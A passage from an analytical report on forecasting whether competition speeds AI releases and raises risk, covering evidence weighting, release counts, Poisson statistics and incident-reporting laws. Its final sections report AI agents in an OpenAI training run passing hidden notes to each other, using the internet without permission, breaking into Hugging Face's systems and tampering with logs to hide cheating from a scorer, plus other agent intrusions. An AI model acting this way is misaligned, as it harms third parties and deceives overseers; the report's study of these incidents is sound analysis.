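Forecasters can multiply likelihood ratios only if the observations are independent both when the claim is true and when it is false. Suppose six labs all speed up their releases, each with the ratio of 1.29 from the first example. Multiplying the six ratios gives about 4.5 and raises belief from 50 to 82 per cent. But if all six sped up because the same new chips reached them in the same month, the six observations count as only one, and belief should rise only to 56 per cent. The problem is shared causes that would affect all the labs even if the claim were false. Competition may also make the labs speed up together, but this is not a problem because the claim asserts that they are competing.

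OpenAI's second delay raises the same problem. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that on 29 September 2026 the company held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over security concerns voiced by its own researchers. If a forecaster multiplies the odds by 0.75 again, as for the first delay, belief falls from 43 to 36 per cent. But OpenAI had tightened its standards after the Hugging Face incident, which would make any later delay more likely.

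The remedy is to estimate the probability of the second delay given that the first had already happened. If that probability is 50 per cent under the competition claim and 55 per cent otherwise, belief in the claim falls only to about 41 per cent. Associated Press also described a broader industry push to slow development. A lab that expects its rivals to slow down too loses less by waiting, so even a lab driven entirely by competition might delay.

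Several reports may come from one source. OpenAI told Axios about the August slow-down before publishing its own post. Newsday and NPR both ran the Associated Press story about GPT-6.1. Before counting reports, a forecaster should trace each one to the person or document that supplied the facts.

### Evidence that labs control

Labs choose much of what outsiders see, and selective disclosure can make a true statement almost no evidence at all. Suppose a careful lab's models pass any given safety test 90 per cent of the time and a careless lab's models pass 50 per cent of the time. If an outsider names one test in advance and the model passes, the likelihood ratio is 1.8, and the probability that the lab is careful rises from 50 to 64 per cent. If the lab instead runs five independent tests and publishes one pass of its choosing, the probability rises only to 51 per cent, because a careless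 lab will have at least one pass about 97 per cent of the time. An outsider therefore needs to know how many tests the lab ran to judge how much a published pass shows.

Outside evaluators reduce this problem but don't remove it. Anthropic gave METR, an independent organisation that assesses AI risks, extensive access to judge how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions freely and was allowed to report when they depended on redacted material. Readers know that evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's interpretation of it.

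Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to give evaluators from several organisations access similar to that of its internal risk teams. The result would then depend less on any one evaluator's judgement or relationship with the company.

Labs also tailor their statements to particular audiences. An executive seeking investment has reason to describe fast progress, while one addressing a regulator may prefer to stress control. Either statement is informative only if the company would probably have said something else, or nothing, had the facts been different.

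A measure can lose its meaning once people act on it. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that labs limit their own progress using pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Each lab would promise not to pass a given level until it could monitor its models well enough. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this measure does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A lab that had reached its limit could therefore put more effort into the later stage, and its models would improve while its published pretraining loss stayed the same.

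Tests can also lose their value if information about the answers gets into a model's training. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting known software flaws. OpenAI worried that information about the answers had reached the model in training, so it built a new version from 20 recently disclosed flaws.

A published forecast can also weaken the evidence by changing the lab's behaviour. If OpenAI had delayed GPT-6 to disprove a widely read forecast of its release date, the delay would be weaker evidence of how it normally behaves.

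### Two accounts of progress at Google DeepMind

In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" in AI research. It also found that AI was automating some parts of the work while humans remained involved. On 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, described recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors, as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he also credited it with a faster launch schedule. Google had launched four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November.

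Both accounts can be true, since AI may do a large share of the programming while chips, experiments and human review still set the overall speed. The News International reports that the share of code changes in which AI did at least about three quarters of the work rose from 44 per cent in April to 91 per cent in September. Yet about 88 per cent of changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions. Conditions may also have changed in the weeks between the report and the interview.

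Each account also suited its likely audience. A finding of rapid acceleration in a safety report could bring demands for stronger safeguards. Investors might welcome the same news in an interview, because Alphabet, Google's parent company, planned to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure that year. If Google would have been almost as likely to make each statement whatever the facts, neither should change a forecast much. The October finding deserves somewhat more weight because it is a specific assessment that later measurements could contradict.

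The disagreement affects the competition claim because, if AI is speeding up research, labs will release models faster even without rivals. Suppose that raises the probability of a faster cadence under the rival explanation from 70 to 85 per cent. Observing the faster cadence would then raise belief in the competition claim from 50 per cent to only 51. There is evidence of this speed-up at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's estimate that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase.

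### Anthropic's correction on computing power

On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that public estimates of the computing power used to train its models had typically been too high. Most of the Claude models released that year were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, or basic arithmetic steps. Labs usually keep such figures secret. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that publishing this one would hurt the company competitively, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report.

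McCandlish also supported lowering the threshold at which regulation applies to large developers' models from 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁵. He thought this would probably affect Anthropic more than most developers, because Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently than they do. A company has little reason to invent facts that would bring more of its own models under regulation, which makes the statement more credible. But the claim of efficiency also appeals to investors, and Anthropic had filed to sell shares to the public in October.

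Kaplan's statement is about "most" of the year's models. One commenter in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, points out that this could exclude the largest and most capable ones. The statement therefore corrects public estimates in general, but it doesn't establish the figure for any particular model.

Overestimates of this kind could bias a test of the competition claim. An outsider who thinks a model needed a huge training run will expect it to be ready late. If the run was much smaller, a launch that looks rushed may have come when the model was ready. Consulting several estimates would not help if they all rested on the same mistaken assumption about efficiency.

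### Ranking sources by the cost of a false statement

A source is more credible when a false statement would cost its author more. Suppose that 90 per cent of labs that completed their safety tests before a launch would announce it, and that 60 per cent of labs that hadn't would make the same announcement in a blog post. The ratio is 1.5, and the post raises belief from 50 to 60 per cent. If the threat of a penalty meant that only 5 per cent would make the false statement in a legally required report, the ratio would be 18 and belief would rise to 95 per cent. These percentages are invented, but the reasoning gives a rough order, from the most costly to the least:

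| Source | Cost of a false statement | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Audited filing | Prosecution, investors' lawsuits and damage to the auditor | The audit covers the accounts, not descriptions of safety work |
| Statutory report, such as an incident report required by state law | Fines or other legal penalties | It covers only what the law asks about |
| Outside evaluation | The evaluator's reputation | The lab may control access and redact evidence |
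| Company post | Embarrassment, and sometimes legal action | The company chooses the subject and the timing |
| Press leak | The outlet's reputation, though an anonymous source may risk little | The source may have a grievance or see only part of the company |
| Rumour | Almost nothing | Nobody can trace it to someone with knowledge |

The order can change in some cases. A company post that admits something damaging may deserve more trust than an evaluation by a firm that depends on the lab for its income. The Dukakis Institute criticizes self-assessment but credits OpenAI with disclosing facts about Astra that went against OpenAI's interest. A leaked message might be the only evidence of why executives chose a launch date.

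A serious objection to ranking legal documents highest is that the penalties that deter false statements also deter revealing ones, so lawyers remove details and add warnings about everything that might go wrong. A filing might warn that competition could lead the company to release products before it has fully tested them. If 95 per cent of companies that cut testing would print that sentence, and so would 90 per cent of companies that don't, reading it should raise a reader's belief that the company cuts testing from 50 to only about 51 per cent, even though the sentence is almost certainly true.

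The objection applies mainly to general warnings. Audited revenue figures and dated accounts of particular incidents are harder to make vague, and readers can check them against later documents. Changes in wording can also be informative. If a company has warned for years that it might shorten its testing and then states that it has done so, its lawyers probably had a reason to change the sentence.

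## Counting model releases and testing claims about their pace

Release cadence is the number of models a lab releases per unit of time, under a stated rule for what counts. It is directly relevant to the first half of the competition claim, that rivalry makes labs release faster. Launches are public, so outsiders can count them without a lab's help. But each lab decides what to launch, what to call it and who gets it first, so two careful people can count releases over the same year and disagree about whether they sped up.

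### What counts as a release

Even a new generation can have several release dates, and GPT-6 counts as one release by generation but three by model. OpenAI opened GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September 2026. Amazon Web Services made it generally available on 8 September (AWS, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock*, 2026). The AI vendor Yotta Labs (2026) dates two more GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, to 22 September. Sol began to reach paying users in ordinary ChatGPT chats on 7 October, and Luna began to reach free users the next day.

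Version numbers are a poor basis for counting releases, because labs choose them. In spring 2026 many people expected a model codenamed Spud to become GPT-6. OpenAI launched it on 23 April as GPT-5.5, and Voiceflow's *GPT-6* notes that the company gave no public reason for the name. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates* (Goldman, 2026) reports that it came six weeks after GPT-5.4. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, conceded that with so many releases "it's probably getting hard to distinguish one from another". A count that leaves out point versions such as 5.4 and 5.5 would miss the model that many took for the next generation, but including them all would let a lab raise its count by splitting one improvement into several releases.

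A lab can also change a model without changing its name. In 2025 Google replaced its preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro with an upgraded preview, a couple of weeks before the stable version was due. The upgrade gained 24 points on LMArena, a leaderboard based on users' votes. Counting every improved model instead of every name raises the total here from one release to at least two.

Whether a limited launch counts as a release depends on how the forecast question is worded. Anthropic made its Mythos Preview available by invitation only in April 2026, according to monkfrom.earth's *Four Frontier AI Models Shipped in Eight Days* (2026). Such a launch would have counted under Manifold's *Will OpenAI release a model referred to as "GPT-6"*, which accepted commercial access for "at least some users", but not under Manifold's *By when will OpenAI broadly release the model*, about GPT-5. Access can also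 be limited when a model is on general sale. Notebookcheck reports that ChatGPT Plus subscribers could use Astra only within the Work and Codex parts of the product, and that the $100 plan allowed 50 chat messages a week.

Outsiders can't count models that a lab uses only internally, so a lab that holds back its best work looks slower than it is. This omission matters most for claims that AI is speeding up AI research, because a lab would presumably use its strongest internal model to build the next one.

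The rule for counting releases can change the verdict on a claim about pace, as Google's summer of 2026 shows. *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (Shao, 2026) reports that the company released four models in its small, fast Flash line in that time. Its flagship, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was due in June but had still not appeared on 3 September. A count of all models would therefore have shown Google releasing faster than ever, even though it had released nothing in the Pro line. A rule based on performance would give a third answer, since it would count Gemini 3.8 Flash despite its name. That model was Google's best on the Artificial Analysis index, though it ranked only tenth overall.

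### Why published counts disagree

Counts disagree on whether the typical gap between model releases grew or shrank between 2024 and 2025. The investment firm ARK, which tracked five US labs, reported that the median gap rose from 13.5 days to 17. *The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) reported that the mean gap fell from 29 days to 14. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026), a machine-made report, adds a much wider count and a much narrower one.

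| Count | What it covers | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARK | Five US labs, median gap | | 13.5 days | 17 days | |
| Segreto | Flagship text and reasoning models, seven labs, mean gap | 38 days | 29 days | 14 days | 8 days, to 16 July |
| Keenable, wide rule | Public language models, ten labs, mean gap | 17.4 days | 6.6 days | 4.3 days | About 4 days, to 31 July |
| Keenable, narrow rule | Models that took first place on one index, average of the last five gaps at the end of the period | | 147.2 days | 15.8 days | 28.2 days, in July |

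Segreto's list also includes five American companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta), but adds DeepSeek and Moonshot from China. If five labs each release a model every 50 days, there is a launch every 10 days on average. With seven labs, there is one about every 7 days. Segreto calls this a composition effect and checks for it by measuring each lab separately. Anthropic's average gap between releases fell from 116 days in 2024 to 55 in 2025, and OpenAI's fell from 103 to 52. Because the gaps shortened at individual American labs, the addition of Chinese launches can't explain the whole disagreement with ARK.

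The mean and median gap between releases can move in opposite directions. If the gaps are 5, 10, 10 and 75 days one year and 15, 16, 18 and 19 the next, the mean falls from 25 days to 17 while the median rises from 10 to 17. This happens when launches come in bursts one year and at regular intervals the next. ARK's short median for 2024 fits that pattern, but it could also result from ARK listing more models per lab than Segreto, who excluded image and video models and counted a family of models launched on the same day as one release. The mean is better for measuring how many models come out in a year, since it depends only on their number and the time they span. The median better describes how long a customer usually waits for the next one.

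The counts also differ on growth in 2026. At the pace of its first seven months, Keenable's wide count would reach about 94 releases for the year, 12 per cent more than in 2025. Segreto's count of flagships was on course to rise by nearly 80 per cent. In *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?*, Tunguz (2026) found that major labs had released about 20 models a month since November 2025, with no upward trend. Labs may have been calling a larger share of their models flagships, which would explain the faster rise in Segreto's count.

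Segreto also warns against extending the trend. Part of the recent speed-up came from labs no longer saving improvements for one large annual launch, a change they can make only once. If the time between releases across the industry kept shrinking at the same rate, a new frontier model would come out every day by around 2029. But at their own rates, Anthropic would not reach daily releases until about 2031, and OpenAI not until 2033.

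### Mollick's claim and the count made to test it

On 19 June 2026 Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who writes about the use of AI at work, proposed using the pace of releases as a sign that AI was helping to build AI. Mollick (2026) wrote on X that if even very limited self-improvement is possible, labs should ship models and products faster. He thought this was happening at Anthropic and OpenAI but not at other labs, including those that had seemed to be catching up the year before.

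SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) tested the claim the next day. SwiftAlerts counted public flagship models and major new versions from the start of 2023, then added up each lab's releases over the latest four quarters. Anthropic had 6, OpenAI 5, Google 4, DeepSeek 2 and Meta 0. Over the whole period, Anthropic's annual rate had roughly tripled and OpenAI's had more than doubled, while Google's had been flat until a burst in the second quarter of 2026. SwiftAlerts concluded that the pattern Mollick described was in the data.

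SwiftAlerts excluded point releases "to avoid rewarding version-number inflation", but its list includes GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, so someone must have judged which numbered updates were major. It acknowledged that other people would draw the line differently. It also counted only models, although Mollick's claim also covered products and harnesses (the software that gives a model tools and a place to work).

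Other counting rules double the figures or change the order of the labs. The gaps between releases that Segreto reports for the first half of 2026 imply about 13 releases a year at Anthropic and 10 at OpenAI. In autumn 2026, LM Market Cap's *AI Model Release Tracker*, an automated list that counts every variant, showed 32 releases from OpenAI over 180 days, 18 from Google and 16 from Anthropic.

The count of zero frontier models for Meta is also disputable. Segreto likewise found that Meta had released no frontier language model since April 2025, but Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) lists Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 among the frontier launches of early July, days before Segreto's list ends.

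Faster releases at two labs would not show why the labs sped up. Besides self-improvement, SwiftAlerts itself named more funding, better management and a decision to ship more often as possible causes. Its argument for self-improvement is that engineers at these labs use their own coding tools to build the next model, so each release helps the next one arrive sooner. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company went from people writing all the code to agents writing entire files. This makes the mechanism plausible, but faster coding may not lead to faster releases if a lab still has to wait for chips.

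New training methods could also explain a faster pace of releases. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that several measures of AI ability began to improve faster around the time reasoning models appeared in 2024. The gains were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. A method that produces quick gains would give labs more models worth releasing, whether people or AI wrote the code.

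Competition would also make labs release models more often, so a rising count does little to show whether self-improvement is the cause. Segreto asserts, without giving figures, that a lab that slows down loses API revenue to its rivals within a quarter.

Mollick's claim stands out because it contrasts labs, but that contrast did not last. On 30 June, he still thought it had "been a while" since a new Google model, as he wrote in *The twilight of the chatbots* on One Useful Thing. By September, Google was releasing a Flash model every few weeks. Constellation Research judged that month that OpenAI had fallen behind its rivals' pace, and by November Artificial Analysis said Google's release pace was still increasing.

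A defender of the claim could reply that Google had now begun to benefit from self-improvement too, and Google did credit long-running loops of AI agents with helping to refine Gemini 3.8 Flash. But Shao reports ordinary reasons for Google to favour Flash models. They take less computing power to modify, so several teams can try different approaches at once. Demand through Google's API had also risen from 16 billion to 22 billion tokens (pieces of text) a minute in a quarter, while computing power remained short. If the claim is compatible with both slow and fast releases from Google, release counts can't refute it. METR's assessment from inside Anthropic is better evidence about the cause, because METR examined how the research was done.

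### How much a small count can show

The usual starting point for counts like these is the Poisson model. It treats releases as independent events that occur at random around a constant average rate. If a lab's true rate is λ releases a year, the probability of exactly *k* releases in a given year is

*P(k) = λᵏ e^(−λ) / k!*

where *e* is about 2.718 and *k!* is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *k*. A lab with a true rate of 4 would release two models or fewer in 24 per cent of years and six or more in 21 per cent. It could easily appear to triple its pace when nothing had changed.

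The same formula gives a range of true rates compatible with an observed count. For Anthropic's six releases, the 95 per cent interval runs from 2.2 to 13.1. At a true rate of 2.2, six or more releases would happen only 2.5 per cent of the time, and at 13.1, six or fewer would be equally rare.

| Lab | Releases in a year | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6 | 2.2 to 13.1 |
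| OpenAI | 5 | 1.6 to 11.7 |
| Google | 4 | 1.1 to 10.2 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 0.2 to 7.2 |
| Meta | 0 | 0 to 3.7 |

A rate of three a year lies inside all five intervals. If all the labs shared one rate, 17 releases would be spread among them at least this unevenly about 15 per cent of the time, by a standard chi-squared test.

To compare two labs directly, take their combined total as given. *Breaking hypothesis testing for failure rates* (2020) shows that the problem then reduces to tossing a coin. Anthropic and DeepSeek made eight releases between them, and if their true rates were equal, each release was as likely to come from one as from the other. The chance that Anthropic would have at least six of the eight is

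*(28 + 8 + 1) / 256 ≈ 14 per cent*

where the three numbers are the ways of getting six, seven and eight heads in eight tosses. Counting equally large gaps in DeepSeek's favour doubles this to 29 per cent. The method is old: *Bayesian index of superiority and the p-value of the conditional test* (2016) cites a paper by Przyborowski and Wilenski that applied it to dodder, a parasitic weed, in samples of clover seed.

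Anthropic's lead over Meta is harder to explain by chance. If the two labs released models at the same rate, Anthropic would make all six releases only 1.6 per cent of the time. But if one Meta release also qualified, the comparable figure, for Anthropic making at least six of the seven, would be 6 per cent, so the strongest contrast in the data depends on one decision about what to count.

Mollick's claim was mainly about how each lab changed over time, so it needs a separate comparison. If Anthropic went from two releases a year to six, the same arithmetic as before gives a 14 per cent probability of a rise at least that large by chance. For OpenAI, going from two to five, the probability is 23 per cent. For the two labs combined, going from four to 11, it is about 6 per cent. The combined result is some evidence of a real increase, but weaker than the steady climb in SwiftAlerts' chart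 suggests. Each point on the chart covers four quarters and shares three of them with the previous point, so one busy quarter raises the line for a whole year.

These calculations depend on releases being independent, which there are good reasons to doubt. According to the background note in Manifold's *Will OpenAI announce a new GPT-5-level model before 1 July 2026?*, OpenAI had planned GPT-5.2 for late December 2025 but moved it up to early December under competitive pressure. If labs respond to rivals' launches in this way, releases will cluster, and the industry-wide count will vary more from year to year than the Poisson model allows.

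Clusters of launches alone are weak evidence of such responses, because random events also cluster. In July 2026 xAI (by then part of SpaceXAI), OpenAI, Meta and Moonshot all launched frontier models within eight days. Segreto's figure for 2026 is an average of one launch every eight days. If launches came at random at that rate, any given eight-day period would have a 2 per cent chance of containing four or more. About 25 such periods had passed since the start of the year, and the chance that at least one of them would contain four or more launches is about 38 per cent.

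Counting clusters instead of single launches is a partial remedy. *Applying the compound Poisson process model* takes this approach to deaths from injuries, since one accident can kill several people. Suppose six launches came in three pairs, with the second launch in each pair made in response to the first. The interval for three events is 0.6 to 8.8, so the interval for launches becomes 1.2 to 17.5, wider than the 2.2 to 13.1 for six independent launches. In a comparison between two labs, a burst that raises both counts partly cancels out. For a lab that ships on a regular schedule, these intervals are too wide, because its launch counts vary less than those of a random process.

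### Forecasts of GPT-5 and GPT-6

Forecasting the date of a single launch avoids the problem of small counts, but "release" still has to be defined. In July 2025, traders on Manifold gave GPT-5 a 24 per cent chance of a broad release before August and a 75 per cent chance before September, which implies a 51 per cent chance of release in August. OpenAI released it on 7 August.

The final estimates on two Metaculus questions were almost as close. *When will OpenAI announce GPT-5?* (H559, 2023) drew about 1,200 forecasters, whose final estimate was 14 August. *When will GPT-5 be available to the general public?* (lbiii, 2024) drew 113, whose final estimate was 12 August. These errors of a week or less are little evidence of skill at long-range forecasting, because the launch was imminent when the final estimates were made. A fair test would also score estimates from the first months after the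 questions opened, in March 2023 and March 2024.

The forecasts for GPT-6 were made much further in advance. In October 2025, the 16 forecasters on the Metaculus question *When will OpenAI release GPT-6?* (exmateriae, 2025) had a central estimate of 9 March 2027, with a range from 26 September 2026 to 15 December 2027. OpenAI announced the model on 3 September 2026, about six months before the central estimate and 23 days before the range began. Metaculus ranges normally cover the middle half of the probability. If this one did, the forecasters put the chance of a launch before 26 September 2026 at one in four.

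The crowd's estimate was also unstable. In mid-September 2025, H559's page listed a central estimate of 6 May 2027 from 15 forecasters. The estimate moved two months earlier in October, then back to 27 May 2027 in November, with 17 forecasters. With so few people, one new participant or a couple of revisions can shift the estimate by weeks. November's range began on 27 October 2026, so the November forecast missed by more than October's.

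The definition of a release matters less here than it did for cadence, but it can still change the result. Willison (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra*, quotes OpenAI's plan to start with a limited set of organisations and reach paying users "over the coming days". The release date comes before October's range whether we count from the first organisations' access or from Amazon's general sale on 8 September. If the question had required access for free users, the date would have been 8 October, inside the range.

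The effect was larger in the Spud episode. At one point traders on Manifold gave a 9 per cent chance that OpenAI would release a model called GPT-6 before June 2026. It did not, so those who bet against the release were right. But if the GPT-6 question had used the GPT-5 question's rule on renamed models, the April launch of GPT-5.5 could have resolved it as "yes", provided OpenAI confirmed that GPT-5.5 was the model everyone expected.

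Anyone grading these questions from web searches would also have found reports of launches that never happened. The web page *OpenAI GPT-6 Beta Access Rollout* (2026) falsely reported that OpenAI had begun to release GPT-6 on 7 March, and gave prices, test scores and a timetable. Hayes (2026) gave another false account on 13 May, in *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 With Agentic Reasoning*. Daily News' *Fictional Report Claims OpenAI Slashed Prices for Non-Existent GPT-5.6 Models* made the opposite mistake and dismissed real OpenAI models as inventions. A release question should therefore name the lab's own release notes as its source, and a grader should confirm that customers can use the model.

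### A prediction for 2027

A prediction about how often labs release models works best if it counts models by improvement, regardless of their names. The prediction about labs that lose first place already does this by counting only models that outscore everything their own lab has sold before. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash could qualify, but a cheaper variant with a lower score could not. Any two scores compared must come from the same version of the index, since the index may change. Globaia, which charts the AI race, stopped using the Artificial Analysis index in November 2026 because its fifth version had re-scored only the newest models.

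SwiftAlerts' figures for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google add up to 15 releases a year, which can serve as a base rate until someone recounts 2026 under the new rule. If the pace stays at 15, the Poisson model gives an 18 per cent chance of at least 19 releases in 2027. If the pace rises by half, to 22.5, the chance is 80 per cent. No other threshold separates the two possibilities better. A forecaster who thinks them equally likely should give the prediction of at least 19 releases a 49 per cent chance. If it comes true, they should raise their probability of a faster pace to 82 per cent, and if it fails, lower that probability to 20 per cent. The result would be somewhat less informative if releases cluster, and neither result would show whether competition was the cause.

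The full prediction is: "Between 1 January and 31 December 2027, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google will together make at least 19 releases. A release occurs on the first day that paying customers in the United States can use a text model without an invitation or an application, if the model scores at least one point higher on Artificial Analysis's overall index than every model the same lab had already put on general sale. Both scores must come from the same version of the index, with each model at its highest-scoring setting. Previews and updates under an old name count if they meet these conditions. A model that reaches customers in stages counts once, and several models that one lab launches on the same day count as one release. The labs' release notes and the index scores published by 31 January 2028 determine the total, and press reports alone are not enough. Three referees chosen before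 2027 will settle any question these sources and rules do not answer, and will choose a replacement if the index closes. The estimated probability that the prediction is correct is 49 per cent."

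## Counting safety incidents and testing claims about their frequency

Testing the second half of the competition claim, that labs accept more risk, requires counting safety incidents. This is harder for outsiders than counting releases, because when a model misbehaves during a test, people outside the company may never learn of it. Several laws now require labs to report some incidents to officials, but the laws define incidents narrowly, and the public will see little of what labs report.

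### What the laws and databases count

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The statute, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- access to a model's weights without permission, or their theft or alteration, "that results in death or bodily injury"
- "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk"
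- "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury"
- a model's use of "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk"

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Booth (2026) wrote in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that labs have to disclose only incidents that risk harm on this scale. The statute is somewhat wider, since labs also have to disclose an incident that injures one person if the injury results from a loss of control or from stolen weights.

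New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses almost the same definition. So does Illinois's SB 315, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). An earlier text of the New York law covered more events, including the escape of a model's weights and the critical failure of technical or administrative controls, according to the National Law Review. California's law defines the term in two ways. Its whistleblower section, as FindLaw prints it, also counts weight thefts that damage property, so the law might protect an employee for reporting something that the company doesn't have to report.

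The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold for harm. It defines a "serious incident" as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" must report these incidents. The Act presumes that any such model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses this risk.

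Editors of the AI Incident Database, which has no legal force, collect public reports of events in which an AI system allegedly harmed, or nearly harmed, people, property or the environment. The database's totals therefore depend partly on how much journalists write about AI.

| Rule | Deadline | Who sees the reports |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | California's Office of Emergency Services, which may pass them to the legislature, the governor, state agencies and the federal government |
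| RAISE Act | 72 hours after the lab has good reason to believe an incident occurred; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | A new state office, which may share them with other agencies |
| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, under a voluntary code | The European AI Office and national authorities |
| AI Incident Database | None | Everyone |

Both states exempt the reports from their public-records laws, as Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes of New York. California's office must publish anonymised totals every year from January 2027, according to the statute's reporting section on Counsel Stack. New York's will follow from January 2028, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Narayan's *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports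 Nationwide Without New Legislation* (2026) proposes that states exchange the confidential reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. That would help officials, but forecasters would still have only totals without company names, which they can't use to settle a question about a particular lab.

The 10²⁶ threshold may also leave out many models in daily use. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below it, as Kaplan wrote in Anthropic's December post on pacing the frontier. California encourages developers to report incidents involving smaller models but does not require them to. So a lab could truthfully report no critical safety incidents in a year when its most popular models had several.

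### Four dates for one event

A safety incident has dates of occurrence, detection, disclosure, and attribution (when someone works out whose system was responsible). The break-in at Hugging Face shows that these dates can be far apart and can come in a different order. The table draws on OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Sabin's *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (2026), and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

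| Date in 2026 | Event | Kind of date |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in an OpenAI training run leaves an unapproved note for other agents | Occurrence |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices such messages, and agents using the internet without permission | Partial detection |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff on call let the test continue | Partial detection |
| 10–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems | Occurrence |
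| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has stopped an intrusion by an unidentified AI agent | Detection and disclosure by the victim |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI investigates a new alert and traces the intrusion to its own agents | Detection and attribution |
| 21 July | OpenAI admits responsibility | Disclosure of the attribution |
| 26 August | OpenAI and two outside research groups publish fuller findings | Further disclosure |
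| 25 September | OpenAI adds new findings about effects on third parties | Further disclosure |

Suppose a forecasting question had asked whether an OpenAI model would break into another company's systems by 17 July. A grader who settled it the next morning would have answered no, even though the break-in had happened and Hugging Face, the victim, had announced it. OpenAI didn't yet know that its model was responsible. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that on 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

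The choice of detection date also affects when legal deadlines fall. OpenAI made its admission a day after it identified its agents, well within the time either state would allow. But if the 27 June alert had counted as discovering a reportable incident, California's 15 days would have run out on 12 July, while the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems.

Other incidents took longer to come out. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) records that Google's Gemini hacked three companies in May, which Google confirmed only after The Wall Street Journal asked. An OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for health statistics on 18 June. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made this public and complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it. According to SecurityWeek, OpenAI's agents apparently began hijacking another site in May, and no one noticed for three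 months.

Because of such lags, the count for any recent period is too low. A forecaster can correct for this using the lags of earlier incidents. If 40 per cent of those incidents became public within three months, four known incidents from the latest quarter suggest a final total of about ten.

This correction assumes that people look equally hard for incidents in every period, which isn't true of 2026. OpenAI is reviewing its agents' past activity month by month, working backwards from July, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). Until it finishes, June will seem worse than the previous winter partly because OpenAI reviewed June first.

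### Whether the break-in counts, and how many times

In July, Arnold and Llerena concluded that the state laws arguably did not oblige OpenAI to report the break-in. Nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the clause on deception could have required a report. The agents were taking a test of hacking skill, so the exception for tests designed to elicit deception probably didn't apply. But public accounts did not yet show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Arnold and Llerena also doubted that an intrusion with limited losses demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

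The August findings change part of this analysis. METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, found that the agents had tampered with records of their own actions to hide their cheating from the program they thought would score them. This looks like deception, though a lawyer could argue that a scoring program is not one of OpenAI's "controls or monitoring". OpenAI also called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world, which would make it awkward for the company to deny that the risk had increased.

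Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, wrote that the bill, as the legislature first passed it, would have required OpenAI to disclose the break-in. He blamed lobbying by OpenAI and others for the change. Bores has an interest in defending his bill, but its clause on failed controls seems to describe what happened.

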